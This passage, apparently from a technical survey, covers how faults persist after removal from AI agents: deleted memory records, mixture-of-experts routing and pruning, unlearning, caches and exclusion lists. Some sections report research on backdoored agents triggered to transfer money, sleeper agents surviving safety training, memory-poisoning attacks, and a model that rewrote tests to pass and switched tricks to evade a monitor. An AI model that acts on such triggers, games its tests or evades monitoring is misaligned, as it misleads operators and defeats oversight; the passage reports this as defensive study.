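The system answered 45.4% of questions correctly when each question had its own network, built only from the conversations that belonged to it, but 30.0% when all 500 sets of conversations shared one network. Removing a tenth of the facts recovered none of the lost accuracy.

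The score also entrenches frequently used facts. Frequency of use counts for 25% of the score and does not fade with time. If a fact's frequency rating stays at 0.4 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, frequency alone keeps the score at 0.10 or higher, so the system never removes the fact, even after it becomes false.

### Rare records that matter

Time limits and disuse rules delete a record when the gap between its uses is longer than the limit, and the loss barely changes average scores. Suppose one task in 500 needs a certain record, and the system applies the disuse rule from the health-records test, with a check every 200 tasks. There is a 67% chance that no task needs the record between two checks, in which case the rule removes it. Losing it can lower the overall success rate by at most 0.2 points, which is too little for any experiment described here to detect. If the record explains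 how to restore a database after a crash, the operator will notice the loss only after a crash, when the record is needed.

An operator can protect such records by exempting them from the rule by name, or by archiving instead of erasing. A simpler safeguard is to keep anything that has ever been retrieved. In memory-daemon, a small tool for sharing knowledge within a team, a cleanup routine called the *quality loop* removes an item only if it is more than 24 hours old, has a low score and has never been retrieved. This saves some rare records, but not a recovery procedure that nobody has needed yet, and it permanently protects a faulty item that somebody retrieved once.

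Explicit deletion can also remove good records. Gu and colleagues recommend it for content that must be removed immediately, such as dangerous material or personal data that a user wants erased, because decay doesn't guarantee when a memory will disappear. In a test on records from a China Mobile customer-service assistant, their framework eliminated all the hazardous content and retained more than 70% of the high-value content, so up to 30% of the valuable material may have been lost.

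Outdated records can also be worth keeping to answer questions about the past. Chauhan and colleagues found that archiving superseded information hurt performance on such questions. For example, an agent may need a customer's old address to say where last year's parcel went, even though that address would be wrong for a delivery today. Zep marks the old entry as invalid but keeps it, so the agent can answer questions about both the past and the present as long as it reads the mark.

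## Removing faults stored in model weights

A skill or a memory record is a separate item, so it is easy to delete once someone has shown that it is faulty. Faults in a model's weights are harder to remove because the same weights usually affect many abilities. The closest thing to a separate part is an expert, a sub-network in a mixture-of-experts model. Most experiments on removal from weights involve hazardous knowledge, deliberately planted behaviours, or experts removed to save memory, so they provide only indirect evidence about ordinary faults.

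### How experts get their training

In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router scores every expert for the current token. The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores, a step called top-*k* selection. It converts their scores into shares that add up to 1 and combines the experts' outputs in those proportions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and runs four of them per token.

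Experts learn from the tokens they process. Teng, Li and Wen (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that rarely used experts get too little training signal. Such an expert stays weak, which makes the router even less likely to select it. This loop can deprive an expert of training merely because it had a bad start.

Developers usually try to prevent this, often by adding a load-balancing penalty to the training loss:

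penalty = *n*(*f*₁*P*₁ + *f*₂*P*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens for which the layer selects expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is that expert's average share of the routing weight. With four experts and one selected per token, the penalty is 1 if all four get the same number of tokens, 2 if two of them split the tokens equally, and 4 if one gets every token. After each batch, another method slightly raises the scores of experts that got fewer tokens than average and lowers the scores of those that got more by the same amount.

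Both methods depend on an expert's traffic, not its quality, so they send tokens to a weak expert whatever the reason for its low use. Normal training therefore keeps training the experts that a disuse rule would cut off. Teng and colleagues go further and repair weak experts rather than retire them, by giving extra training weight to the experts with the highest losses. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%.

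### How slowly a router abandons an expert

*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses how routing shares change during training without a balancing term. In the simplest case, a layer has two experts, and the router gives a share *x* to the faulty expert and 1 − *x* to the good one. Suppose moving share to the faulty expert raises the loss at a constant rate *D*.

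Training doesn't change the shares directly. It changes the two scores, and the softmax function turns the gap between them into shares. A small change in the gap changes *x* by *x*(1 − *x*) times as much. The faulty expert's score therefore affects the loss at the rate *Dx*(1 − *x*), and the good expert's score has the opposite effect. Gradient descent lowers the first score and raises the second, each at that rate, so the gap moves at 2*Dx*(1 − *x*). To get the change in the share, multiply by *x*(1 − *x*) again:

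rate of change of *x* = −2*Dx*²(1 − *x*)²

When *x* is small, this is about −2*Dx*², which means that 1/*x* grows steadily at the rate 2*D*. A fall from 10% to 1% takes 1/*x* from 10 to 100, which needs a time of 90/(2*D*) = 45/*D*. A fall from 1% to 0.1% takes 1/*x* from 100 to 1,000 and needs 450/*D*. (Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. Keeping the factor (1 − *x*)² gives about 47/*D* and 452/*D*.)

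The decline slows as an expert's share of the output shrinks, for two reasons. The expert has little effect on the loss, so training barely changes its score, and even when its score does change, its already small share barely moves. With exponential weights, by contrast, each tenfold fall in the share would take about 2.3/*D*.

An expert's share of the routing may never reach zero. Xu and colleagues also studied a simplified model in which the experts themselves learn, all towards the same target. In that model, every expert ends up with a positive share, however slowly the experts learn, but the routing can first stay concentrated on a few of them for a long time.

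In a real model, top-*k* selection stops this process early. Once the faulty expert's score for a token drops out of the top *k*, the expert has no effect on the output for that token. If the layer computes shares only among the selected experts, the score also has no effect on the task loss, so training stops lowering it. The expert remains intact, and the router may still select it for other tokens.

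### How a suppressed expert comes back

The two-expert equation also describes recovery. If somebody fixes the faulty expert so that it has a constant advantage *D*, its share takes a time of about 40/*D* to climb from 1% to 5%, but about 490/*D* to climb from 0.1% to 5%. An expert's share therefore takes longer to recover after a fix if the router has starved it for longer.

Recovery can be much faster with three or more experts. If the experts the router uses most also perform worst, they lose share quickly, and a suppressed expert gains some of it even if it is no better than the average of the others. Xu and colleagues show that when this effect stays strong throughout, making the starting share ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the recovery time, whereas with two experts it multiplies the time by about ten.

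They also tested recovery in a small language model with six layers, eight experts per layer and two experts per token, trained on news text with no load balancing. In each middle layer, they pushed one expert's average share down to between 0.5% and 4% and continued training. An expert counted as recovered when its share was at least 5% at two checks in a row, 64 steps apart. The average recovery time was 796 steps, with experts that had not recovered by step 1,024 counted as taking 1,024 steps.

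In a matched set of runs, the researchers removed part of the training signal that distinguished the suppressed expert from a rival on one class of text. Recovery took 44 steps longer on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 58. This is good evidence that the training signal helps to bring experts back, but the experiment didn't test the predicted recovery times. The experiment also shows that an expert that receives very few tokens can return during ordinary training without a balancing term, so an operator who wants to keep a faulty expert out of use has to block or delete it.

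### Cutting experts out

Developers do delete experts, which is called pruning, but to save memory rather than to remove faults. They usually rank the experts by some measure of importance and delete the lowest-ranked. If they measure importance by use, they delete the experts that were already receiving the least input.

Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, removed a quarter of the experts in gpt-oss-20b (192 of 768). OpenAI trained this model with an unusually strong balancing penalty, so each expert in a layer gets about 3.1% of the traffic, and how often an expert is used indicates little about its importance. The researchers compared three ways of ranking the experts. Router mass adds up an expert's routing probabilities, so it is the closest to a disuse rule. REAP also factors in the size of the expert's outputs. Their own method, MESA, measures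 routing separately for each subject and protects the subject that would lose the most.

| Version | AIME 2025 (competition maths) | GSM8K (school maths) | GPQA (graduate science) | MMLU (broad knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | 76.7% | 88.9% | 64.5% | 84.0% |
| Pruned by router mass | 46.7% | 83.2% | 56.9% | 80.3% |
| Pruned by REAP | 73.3% | 89.3% | 47.7% | 77.4% |
| Pruned by MESA | 63.3% | 92.9% | 65.5% | 79.5% |

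Ranking by router mass lowered competition maths scores by 30 points. REAP preserved most of that ability but lowered graduate science scores by 17 points. An overall average would hide much of this damage.

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), was misleading. Removing experts at random improved it from 126 to 41 but lowered the GSM8K score to 78.5% and the AIME score to 33.3%. In Mixtral-8x7B, which was trained with much weaker balancing, perplexity and accuracy got worse together.

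Removing one faulty expert should reduce the model's performance far less than removing 192. But an expert, like a skill, can hurt performance in one subject and help in another, so the operator should test the model on several subjects after removing an expert.

### Whether unrewarded behaviour fades

Most learned behaviours have no share of router traffic that an operator could monitor or cut. The closest equivalent to cutting off their resources is to stop rewarding them and hope that further training gradually removes them.

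Training on new data may not remove a fault. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the current training data. If a behaviour appears only in situations that the new data never includes, it does not affect that loss, so the training does not act directly against it. The training may still damage the behaviour by accident when it changes weights that the behaviour also depends on.

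Weight decay is an exception because it shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so anything that training doesn't reinforce gradually fades. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, an unreinforced weight halves in about 23,000 steps. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that first memorised the answers to modular addition problems and then developed a general method, after which weight decay removed the memorised answers. However, that network had learned a better way to do the same job, and there may be no such replacement for a planted or faulty behaviour.

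*Backdoor4Good* (2026) measured how ordinary further training affects planted behaviours. The researchers trained models to respond to a trigger in a specific way, then fine-tuned them on other data. The behaviours often survived further instruction training, which resembled the models' earlier training. Training on code, which differed more from it, weakened some of them. This fits the idea that such behaviours weaken as a side effect of changes to shared weights.

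In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model that can use tools, to take a damaging action when it met a trigger. For example, a certain range of network addresses might make it transfer money. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly, so the researchers tried installing a second, known trigger. Over 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original behaviours. The rest survived in full or in part, or the old trigger started to set off the second trigger's action.

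The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. After that, the model took the original harmful action less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. But when they examined the internal activations of one cleaned model, they found traces of the old trigger, which the model still seemed to detect even though it no longer acted on it.

This tests a specific defence, and the extra training itself installed a second trigger. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which some planted behaviours persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

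Good abilities can fade from disuse too. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning that stopped practising certain tasks before step 350. By step 500, its average reward on those tasks had fallen by about 0.10, to roughly 0.85, and the share of those tasks it solved in all four attempts had fallen from about 87% to about 70%. Part of the loss was in formatting, since badly formed or cut-off attempts rose about tenfold. The decline did not show in the training statistics, which covered only the tasks still in use.

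The data a model keeps training on may affect its habits more than how long ago the reward changed. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners learned a rule of conduct from humans and then moved to a sandbox that rewarded only finishing the task. A network that kept replaying all its old experience almost never broke the rule, while networks without replay ended up breaking it at least 99.9% of the time. Replay also preserved rule-breaking. When 2,000 generations in the sandbox came first, learners with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 generations with humans. An operator who wants a bad habit to fade should therefore remove the examples that taught it from any data the model will train on again.

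### Hiding knowledge without removing it

Unlearning methods train a model to do badly on chosen material while keeping its other abilities. One widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations on that material in a random direction and is designed to leave them unchanged on other material.

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that such methods mostly blocked a model's knowledge instead of erasing it. The researchers estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the answers that the model was supposed to forget. Neurons that supported those answers kept much of their influence, though erasing the knowledge should have removed most of it. The larger change was an increase in the influence of neurons that opposed the answers.

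Later training can bring back facts that a model was made to forget. In one experiment, researchers made a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters forget facts about celebrities, then retrained it on 10% of those facts. The model got 53% of the other forgotten facts right when the unlearning method was RMU, and 68% when it was gradient ascent, which reverses the training signal. The retraining did not include those other facts, so they must have survived in some form. When the researchers retrained the model on general instructions instead, the figures were 14% and 17%. These results are weaker evidence, since guessing would get about a third of the questions right.

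As a fix, Yang and colleagues propose penalising any growth in the neurons' opposing influence while the model unlearns. With this penalty, the same retraining on 10% of the facts restored only 15% of the others.

Failing to extract knowledge from a model is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) instead compare the model's activations on questions that name a subject with its activations on the same questions without the name. The differences tend to point in similar directions when the model knows the subject and scatter when it does not. This measure distinguished Harry Potter from a set of invented authors in all ten models tested.

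It was less reliable after unlearning. When the researchers tried to revive the knowledge with examples in the prompt, more scatter was associated with less recovery (rank correlation of about −0.5). But the direction of the relationship depended on the recovery method, so the measure can't yet replace trying to retrain the model.

### Training knowledge into a removable part

Another approach is to decide in advance where the model will store the knowledge. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues published such a method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. In their main test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology.

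Before training, they set aside a small part of every layer for biology: 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Training then treated three groups of text differently:

| Text | What happens in training | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The system cancels updates to the general weights | Biology weights only |
| A tenth of the other text | The system switches the biology weights off | General weights only |
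| The remaining text | Ordinary training | All weights |

The first rule keeps biology out of the general weights, and the second trains the model to work without its biology weights. After training, the researchers set all the biology weights to zero.

The third group matters because labels are never perfect, so some of the remaining articles contain biology. Once the biology weights hold most of the biology knowledge, an unlabelled passage on the subject mainly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues measured how much still leaks into the general weights in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled and then removed the Spanish weights. The Spanish ability that remained was about what ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would produce, a leak of under 1%.

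To find out whether the biology had really gone, they fine-tuned each Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps it needed to do as well on biology as a model trained on everything:

| Model | Steps to regain the baseline | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Never trained on biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Never trained on biology or related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
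| SGTM, biology part removed | 350 | 92 million |

A model that has never seen a subject has to learn it from scratch, so the filtered models show roughly how long that takes. The SGTM model took as long as the stricter of the two filtered models, while the RMU model took only a seventh as long because it still had much of the knowledge. However, SGTM left the model slightly worse at everything, which may also slow relearning. When the researchers compared it with a filtered model that was equally weak overall and had never read the biology articles, the two behaved alike in the later stages.

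SGTM has to start before the model learns the material, so an operator can't use it on an unexpected fault discovered after training. In a finished model, biology is already spread through weights that are also used for other abilities, and controlling later updates doesn't move it. SGTM also needs about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. The researchers tested models that were tiny by current standards, and measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could do with the knowledge. After removal, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

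### Moving knowledge after training

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that partly avoids the need to plan ahead because it works on a finished mixture-of-experts model. REX combines starvation with deletion. It finds the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text, adds copies of them to the model, and then trains the model further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts. General text updates only the original experts and can't use the new ones, so the hazardous knowledge in the original experts gets no training signal and fades.

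The fading is incomplete, so after cutting out the new experts, Jin and colleagues still need a light round of RMU to deal with what is left in the rest of the model. They tested the result on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 25% and the original Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores 83.2%. With REX, the model scored 32.4%, which rose to 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data. With RMU alone, it scored 44.1%, which rose to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning.

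This is a large difference, and it comes from a model over a hundred times the size of the one in the Wikipedia test. But in the REX procedure, the developer reattaches the removable experts during fine-tuning so that they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that comes back, then removes them again. The figures are therefore better evidence about fine-tuning by the developer than about fine-tuning by someone who has only the public version.

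### Removing a learned behaviour

The same approach can work on behaviours. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward hacking. Before reinforcement learning begins, the paper's method, GRAFT, adds two small sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to throw away. During training, a monitor checks each attempt. If it flags a hack, training updates only the disposable set on that attempt. Otherwise it updates both sets. After training, the operator deletes the disposable set.

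The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by rewriting the test. Their monitor recognised only the crudest trick, a test that always passes. When they penalised the model for flagged attempts, it gave up that trick and learned another, removing a rule from the test in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the monitor never affects the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for evading it. The model used the crude trick in up to 38% of attempts during training, but hardly cheated once the researchers deleted the disposable neurons. Its success rate on puzzles where cheating was impossible was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

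Operators can add GRAFT to a finished model, but only before the training stage that teaches the fault. They also need a monitor that catches at least some examples of the fault. If the disposable neurons learn something too specific to the hacks that the monitor catches, other hacks can survive the deletion. The disposable neurons can also learn useful skills, which are then deleted with them. GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. In some settings, the model produced only hacks during training, so it had no honest attempts to learn from.

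### Damage to nearby knowledge

All these methods can damage things the operator wanted to keep. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the Llama model's accuracy on facts it was meant to retain fell from 89% to 78% after unlearning with RMU and to 58% after unlearning with gradient ascent.

Deleting material from a model tends to do the most harm to whatever most resembles it. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) made image classifiers forget the handwritten digit 9 and compared each with a model retrained from scratch without any nines. The digits that the model represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy. For a simple linear model, they prove that the extra error on another example is proportional to the square of its similarity to the deleted one, so an example half as similar has about a quarter of the extra error.

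Further training on the retained examples restored performance on those examples but didn't fully restore it on new ones close to the deleted material. A test that reuses the repair data would therefore miss some of the damage. Operators should test a removal on new cases that resemble the fault, because an average over all tasks may show almost none of the damage to them.

The closest match to the outdated build skill is a model that has learned an outdated function. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested eight unlearning methods on three small coding models that still suggested functions their libraries had marked for removal. Gradient ascent and two other methods strongly suppressed the old functions but disrupted more of the models' good code. Two gentler methods preserved more of the good code but suppressed the old functions less. Gradient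 difference, which reverses the training signal on the outdated examples while continuing to train on good ones, was the best compromise.

Functions that went out of date after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove, and these are the ones an operator is most likely to discover in service. An easier option is to leave the weights alone and check the output, discarding any code that calls an outdated function and having the model continue from the current function. The fault stays in the model and each correction takes extra time, but the operator avoids damaging the model's other knowledge and doesn't have to withdraw the whole model.

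## What survives a removal: copied errors and cached answers

Deleting a component stops it from causing new errors directly, but its earlier output may still be in use. Suppose a maintainer deletes the outdated build skill after the agent has used it for a month. The agent's memory still holds records of runs that installed the old package version, and a summary of that month may describe the old version as the project's standard. A cache may hold an answer about how to build the project, and a helper agent may have the skill's text in its prompt. Any of these can cause lock-in by reproducing the fault after the skill is gone.

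### How agents repeat their own mistakes

Xiong and colleagues use "experience-following" to mean an agent's tendency to imitate the past runs it retrieves, especially when the tasks are similar. They found it in all three of their agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini, and again when they switched to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. This tendency is useful when the stored output is right, but when the output is wrong, the agent repeats the error, and storing the new run adds a second bad example.

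The effect on success rates depends on what the agent stores:

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Only runs that passed the strict evaluator | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents performed worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing, even though storing every run gave the health-records agent about 2,400 examples to draw on instead of 100.

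These scores could reflect copied errors, but a large memory might also bring up less suitable examples. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues ran an error-free comparison with the driving agent. For each task, they kept the same retrieved example but replaced the agent's stored plan with the correct path. Any difference in performance then comes from errors in the stored plans. The agent did worse with its own plans from the start, and the gap widened over time when it stored every run or relied on the coarse evaluator. With the strict evaluator, the gap narrowed, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own plans than with the correct ones.

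In another test, they added noise to the driving agent's starting memory and prevented the agent from storing new records. Performance still dropped sharply within 500 tasks, so bad records do harm even when they aren't copied into new ones.

Whether copies multiply or die out depends on how many each record produces. Suppose an agent retrieves a faulty record for 20 tasks before someone deletes it, and repeats the error in 12 of them. If the evaluator approves half of those bad results for storage, deleting the original leaves six copies, each of which can produce more. If the evaluator approves only 5%, each record leaves 0.6 copies on average, and the whole line ends after about 1.5 copies. With these numbers, the evaluator has to reject about 92% of the repeated errors to stop them from multiplying. (The copies compete for the same tasks, so their growth slows eventually.)

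Copying also weakens history-based deletion, which removes records based on the results of the runs that used them. Every copy starts without a history, so the rule can't remove it until the agent has used it several times.

### Planted errors

An attacker can start this process on purpose. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that plant harmless-looking records in an agent's memory. The records mislead the agent only in a particular context, so inspecting them one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. When a record misleads the agent, the agent stores the bad result as a precedent, which strengthens the error and makes similar attacks easier. The paper calls this a self-reinforcing error cycle. Deleting the planted record at that point leaves the precedents in place.

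*A-MemGuard* compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to, and flags a memory whose reasoning conflicts with the rest. It also turns each failure it detects into a short lesson, which the agent consults before later actions. The lessons are stored in a separate memory from the records that caused the failures. Across several benchmarks, *A-MemGuard* cut the attackers' success rate by more than 95%, with little loss of ordinary performance.

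That is strong evidence about planted records, but it may not apply to a component that has been faulty for a long time. Comparing a record with related memories works only if most of those memories are sound. If the build skill has shaped every build for a month, most of the build records contain the old version, and a correct record would look suspicious.

### Summaries and conclusions

Agents also condense their records into summaries, facts and user profiles. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested how much of a deleted message survives in these. They planted secrets in ten long conversations, had Qwen2.5-7B write the agent's memory, and then deleted the messages containing the secrets. An attacker with access to all the stored files could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. When the researchers also encrypted each item separately and destroyed the key to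 the deleted message, the attacker recovered 67.

The 67 is the more relevant figure for faulty components, because the agent can retrieve a summary, and that changes what it does. Traces in old database files can expose a secret to a thief but don't affect the agent's behavior. The 67 may include partial leaks. In a test with a smaller model, the attacker recovered 22 of 35 secrets this way, but the model had copied the exact secret into its summaries and facts in only 14 cases. These were also secrets rather than errors, though a model that copies one into a summary will presumably copy the other.

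A deletion command often covers only one of the places where a system stores information. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) notes that removing something from ChatGPT's memory summaries does not guarantee that it disappears from the chat history. Ameur and colleagues found that the delete operation in one version of Mem0 saves the deleted memory's text in a history table.

Repeated summarising can also make an error larger. Lam and colleagues give the invented example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". One rewrite changes this to liking spicy food, the next changes it to loving very spicy food, and the agent eventually recommends ghost pepper wings. Deleting the faulty summariser would leave the error in the user's profile.

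Even after every copy is deleted, the agent may reach the same conclusion again from other records. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, along with ordinary messages that implied each secret without stating it. They then deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from those messages. Given the relevant records that remained, models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages per secret, chosen by a language model, lowered this to between 39% and 76%.

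Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough for the average secret, but the search for messages to delete often missed the right ones. The researchers made the evidence redundant by design, with about 16 combinations of messages that each gave the secret away, so ordinary memories may be easier to clean. Similarly, if an agent has wrongly concluded from several misleading runs that a tool is broken, deleting that conclusion achieves little while the runs are still in memory, because the agent can draw it again.

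Asking the agent is a poor test of whether a deletion worked. In the simplest memory system Zhang and colleagues tested, deleting the direct statements reduced correct answers from 91–95% to 57–60% when the system used its own search. But the models still got at least 96% right when the researchers gave them the surviving evidence. A differently worded question might have led the search to that evidence.

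### Three kinds of cache

A cache saves earlier work so that the system doesn't have to repeat it. Caches in AI systems save different things, and what a cache saves determines whether it can prolong a fault.

| What the cache stores | When the system reuses it | Can it carry a fault after the source is gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for the start of a prompt | The new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens | Not if the fault was in the prompt; yes if it was in the weights and nobody clears the cache |
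| Finished answers | The new question is similar enough | Yes |
| Plans | The new task is similar enough | Yes |

**Prompt computation.** Before a language model writes anything, it processes the prompt and produces intermediate results for every token. A server can keep these results and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text. The results for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so changing the prompt makes the stored results after the change unusable. When a maintainer removes a faulty skill from the prompt, the server has to recompute the results for the text that followed it. This slows the next request, but the new results contain nothing from the skill.

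There are two exceptions. An agent in the middle of a long session may still have the skill's text in its conversation, so the operator should restart such sessions. And if the fault was in the model's weights, the operator has to clear the cache when changing them, because the stored computation came from the old weights.

A semantic cache turns each question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of earlier questions. If the closest one is similar enough, the system returns the stored answer without running the agent. Users can therefore keep getting a faulty skill's answers after the skill has been deleted.

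A cache that matches questions by similarity can return a bad answer in two ways. A stale hit repeats an earlier answer to the same question, even though that answer is out of date or came from a faulty component. A wrong hit returns the answer to a different question. For example, "How do I build release 5?" and "How do I build release 6?" are worded almost identically but may need different answers. Wrong hits can spread a faulty answer to questions that the component never handled. Lowering the similarity threshold saves more computing but causes more wrong hits.

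The rates of stale and wrong hits depend on the threshold, the traffic and how quickly the facts change, so a figure from one service is a poor guide to another. Operators can measure their own rates by taking a random sample of hits, running the agent afresh on the same questions and comparing the answers. If a sample of 300 contains no bad answers, the true rate is probably below 1%. After a removal, the sample should come from entries the system created while the faulty component was in use.

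**Plans.** Some agents save the steps that solved a task and fill in new details when a similar task comes up. A bad step in a saved plan is harder to spot than a bad cached answer, because the final output differs each time. A saved plan can also preserve a workaround. Lam and colleagues describe an agent that learns a complicated workaround for a simple call to another program and keeps using it. If an agent adopted a workaround because a component was broken, it may keep using the workaround after the component is replaced.

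### How long a cached error lasts

Many caches delete entries after a set time. How this affects errors depends on whether that time is counted from the entry's creation or from its last use. Lam and colleagues adopt a formula for fading memories that counts from the last use.

Suppose requests for an entry arrive at random, with an average of *k* per expiry period. The chance that a whole period passes without a request is *e*^(−*k*). If the clock restarts at each use, the entry lapses only when such a gap occurs. After each request, there is a chance of 1 − *e*^(−*k*) that another will arrive in time, so the average number of further answers before the entry lapses is

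(1 − *e*^(−*k*)) / *e*^(−*k*) = *e*^*k* − 1

With a fixed clock, the average is *k*. The last column below shows how long the entry survives, on average, with a restarting clock and an expiry period of one day.

| Requests per period (*k*) | Further answers, fixed clock | Further answers, restarting clock | Average life, restarting clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 days |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.2 days |
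| 5 | 5 | 147 | 29 days |
| 10 | 10 | about 22,000 | 6 years |

An expiry clock that restarts with each request removes an entry only after a period of disuse, so it fails for the most popular errors, just as a limit on idle rounds fails for the outdated build skill. Real traffic is not entirely random, however, and an entry that expires after an hour without a request will probably be cleared on a quiet night, however busy the day was. An entry that expires after a day without a request has no long enough quiet period unless demand drops at weekends.

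With fixed expiry, a wrong cached answer lasts at most one period, and nobody has to find it. The system also discards correct answers on the same schedule and has to compute them again. If the faulty component is still in place when an entry expires, the new answer will be wrong too, so the period should be counted from the component's removal.

Explicit invalidation removes the affected entries as soon as someone finds the fault. This is much faster than waiting out a long expiry period, but the operator has to know which entries to remove. Searching for the old version number would find some of the answers based on the build skill but miss any that give the same bad advice in other words. A cruder method is to include the version of the whole skill library in each entry's lookup key. Any change to the library then makes all the old answers unreachable, so the cache starts empty after every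 edit.

For most systems it makes sense to combine invalidation, for the entries that the operator can identify, with a fixed time limit to catch the rest. The limit can be long for answers that do little harm when wrong but should be short for those that could do serious harm.

### Faults that return in successors

Removing a component can create a new one with the same fault. In Economy of Minds, for example, some replacements are amended versions of bankrupt agents. Qi and colleagues intend the amendment to correct the failure, but a language model that edits a prompt without finding the cause may leave the fault in. The replacement then starts with a new balance.

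Qi and colleagues may have seen this in an experiment on running a neural network efficiently on a specialised chip. Some agents, called Historians, summarised the results of earlier trials. In one run, both descendants of a Historian went bankrupt soon after they appeared, which the researchers attribute to inherited bias. The evidence is a chart of the agents' wealth, so the descendants may have failed for other reasons. The market removed them, but it would not have removed a descendant whose inherited fault made money.

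Correction takes longer when replacements can inherit the fault. In the earlier example, a faulty agent goes bankrupt after about 17 tasks. If each replacement has a 50% chance of inheriting the fault, there are two faulty generations on average, and correction takes about 34 tasks. At 80%, there are five faulty generations on average, and correction takes about 85 tasks. An operator can avoid this by having the replacement written from a description of the job, without the old prompt, but anything useful in that prompt is then lost.

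Systems that write skills from their own failures can also relearn a bad one, which is what exclusion lists are meant to prevent.

### What exclusion lists block

TrackRL removes skills that a randomised comparison shows to be harmful, but keeps a record of them. According to *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, TrackRL turns each proposed skill into a vector and rejects the skill if its similarity to any active skill or any removed harmful skill is 0.90 or more.

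*Selm* keeps a graveyard of up to 50 retired skills and blocks only their exact names from being reused. Once the graveyard is full, each new name replaces an old one, which can then be used again. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, removing the graveyard lowered accuracy on a spreadsheet benchmark from 56.5% to 50.4%. This suggests that bad skills come back when nothing stops them, but other safeguards mattered more. Accuracy fell to 42.5% without the test that every update to the library must pass.

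Both lists can block a good skill. Suppose someone corrects the build skill by changing the version number and leaves the other 30 lines unchanged. TrackRL's check would very probably reject the corrected skill, because it is almost identical to the harmful one. *Selm* would reject it if it kept its old name.

An exclusion list also makes a mistaken removal permanent. *Selm* can retire a skill when the average reward on tasks that used it is very low, which may only mean that the tasks were hard. It can also retire a skill after a language model has voted it down often enough. TrackRL uses better evidence and discounts old comparisons because its model keeps changing, but its exclusions never expire. A skill that hindered the model early in training might help it later, and the system would have no way to detect this.

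A more precise list would store the test that the removed skill failed. A new skill that resembles the old one could then enter if it passed that test. This would admit the corrected build skill and exclude the faulty one even if it were renamed. It requires one extra test for each similar candidate, and it only works for faults that someone can write a test for. For other faults, an operator could let exclusions expire after a model upgrade and give any returning skill a trial period first.

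### Recording where stored items came from

To clean up after a faulty component, an operator needs to know which stored items it influenced, and the items themselves rarely show this. *MemLineage* (2026), which describes a system for tracking the origins of agent memories, points out that when an agent summarizes planted material, its own model really did write the summary. Without a record of what the model read, that summary looks the same as a harmless one.

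Ameur and colleagues propose keeping such a record by listing, for each item the model writes, everything that was in the model's prompt at the time. These are the item's parents. If a parent turns out to be bad, the system can follow the links to every summary, fact and profile entry that descends from it. They prove that any item that doesn't descend from a deleted source is independent of it, provided the sources are independent of each other. They added the record-keeping to Mem0 with about 140 lines of code.

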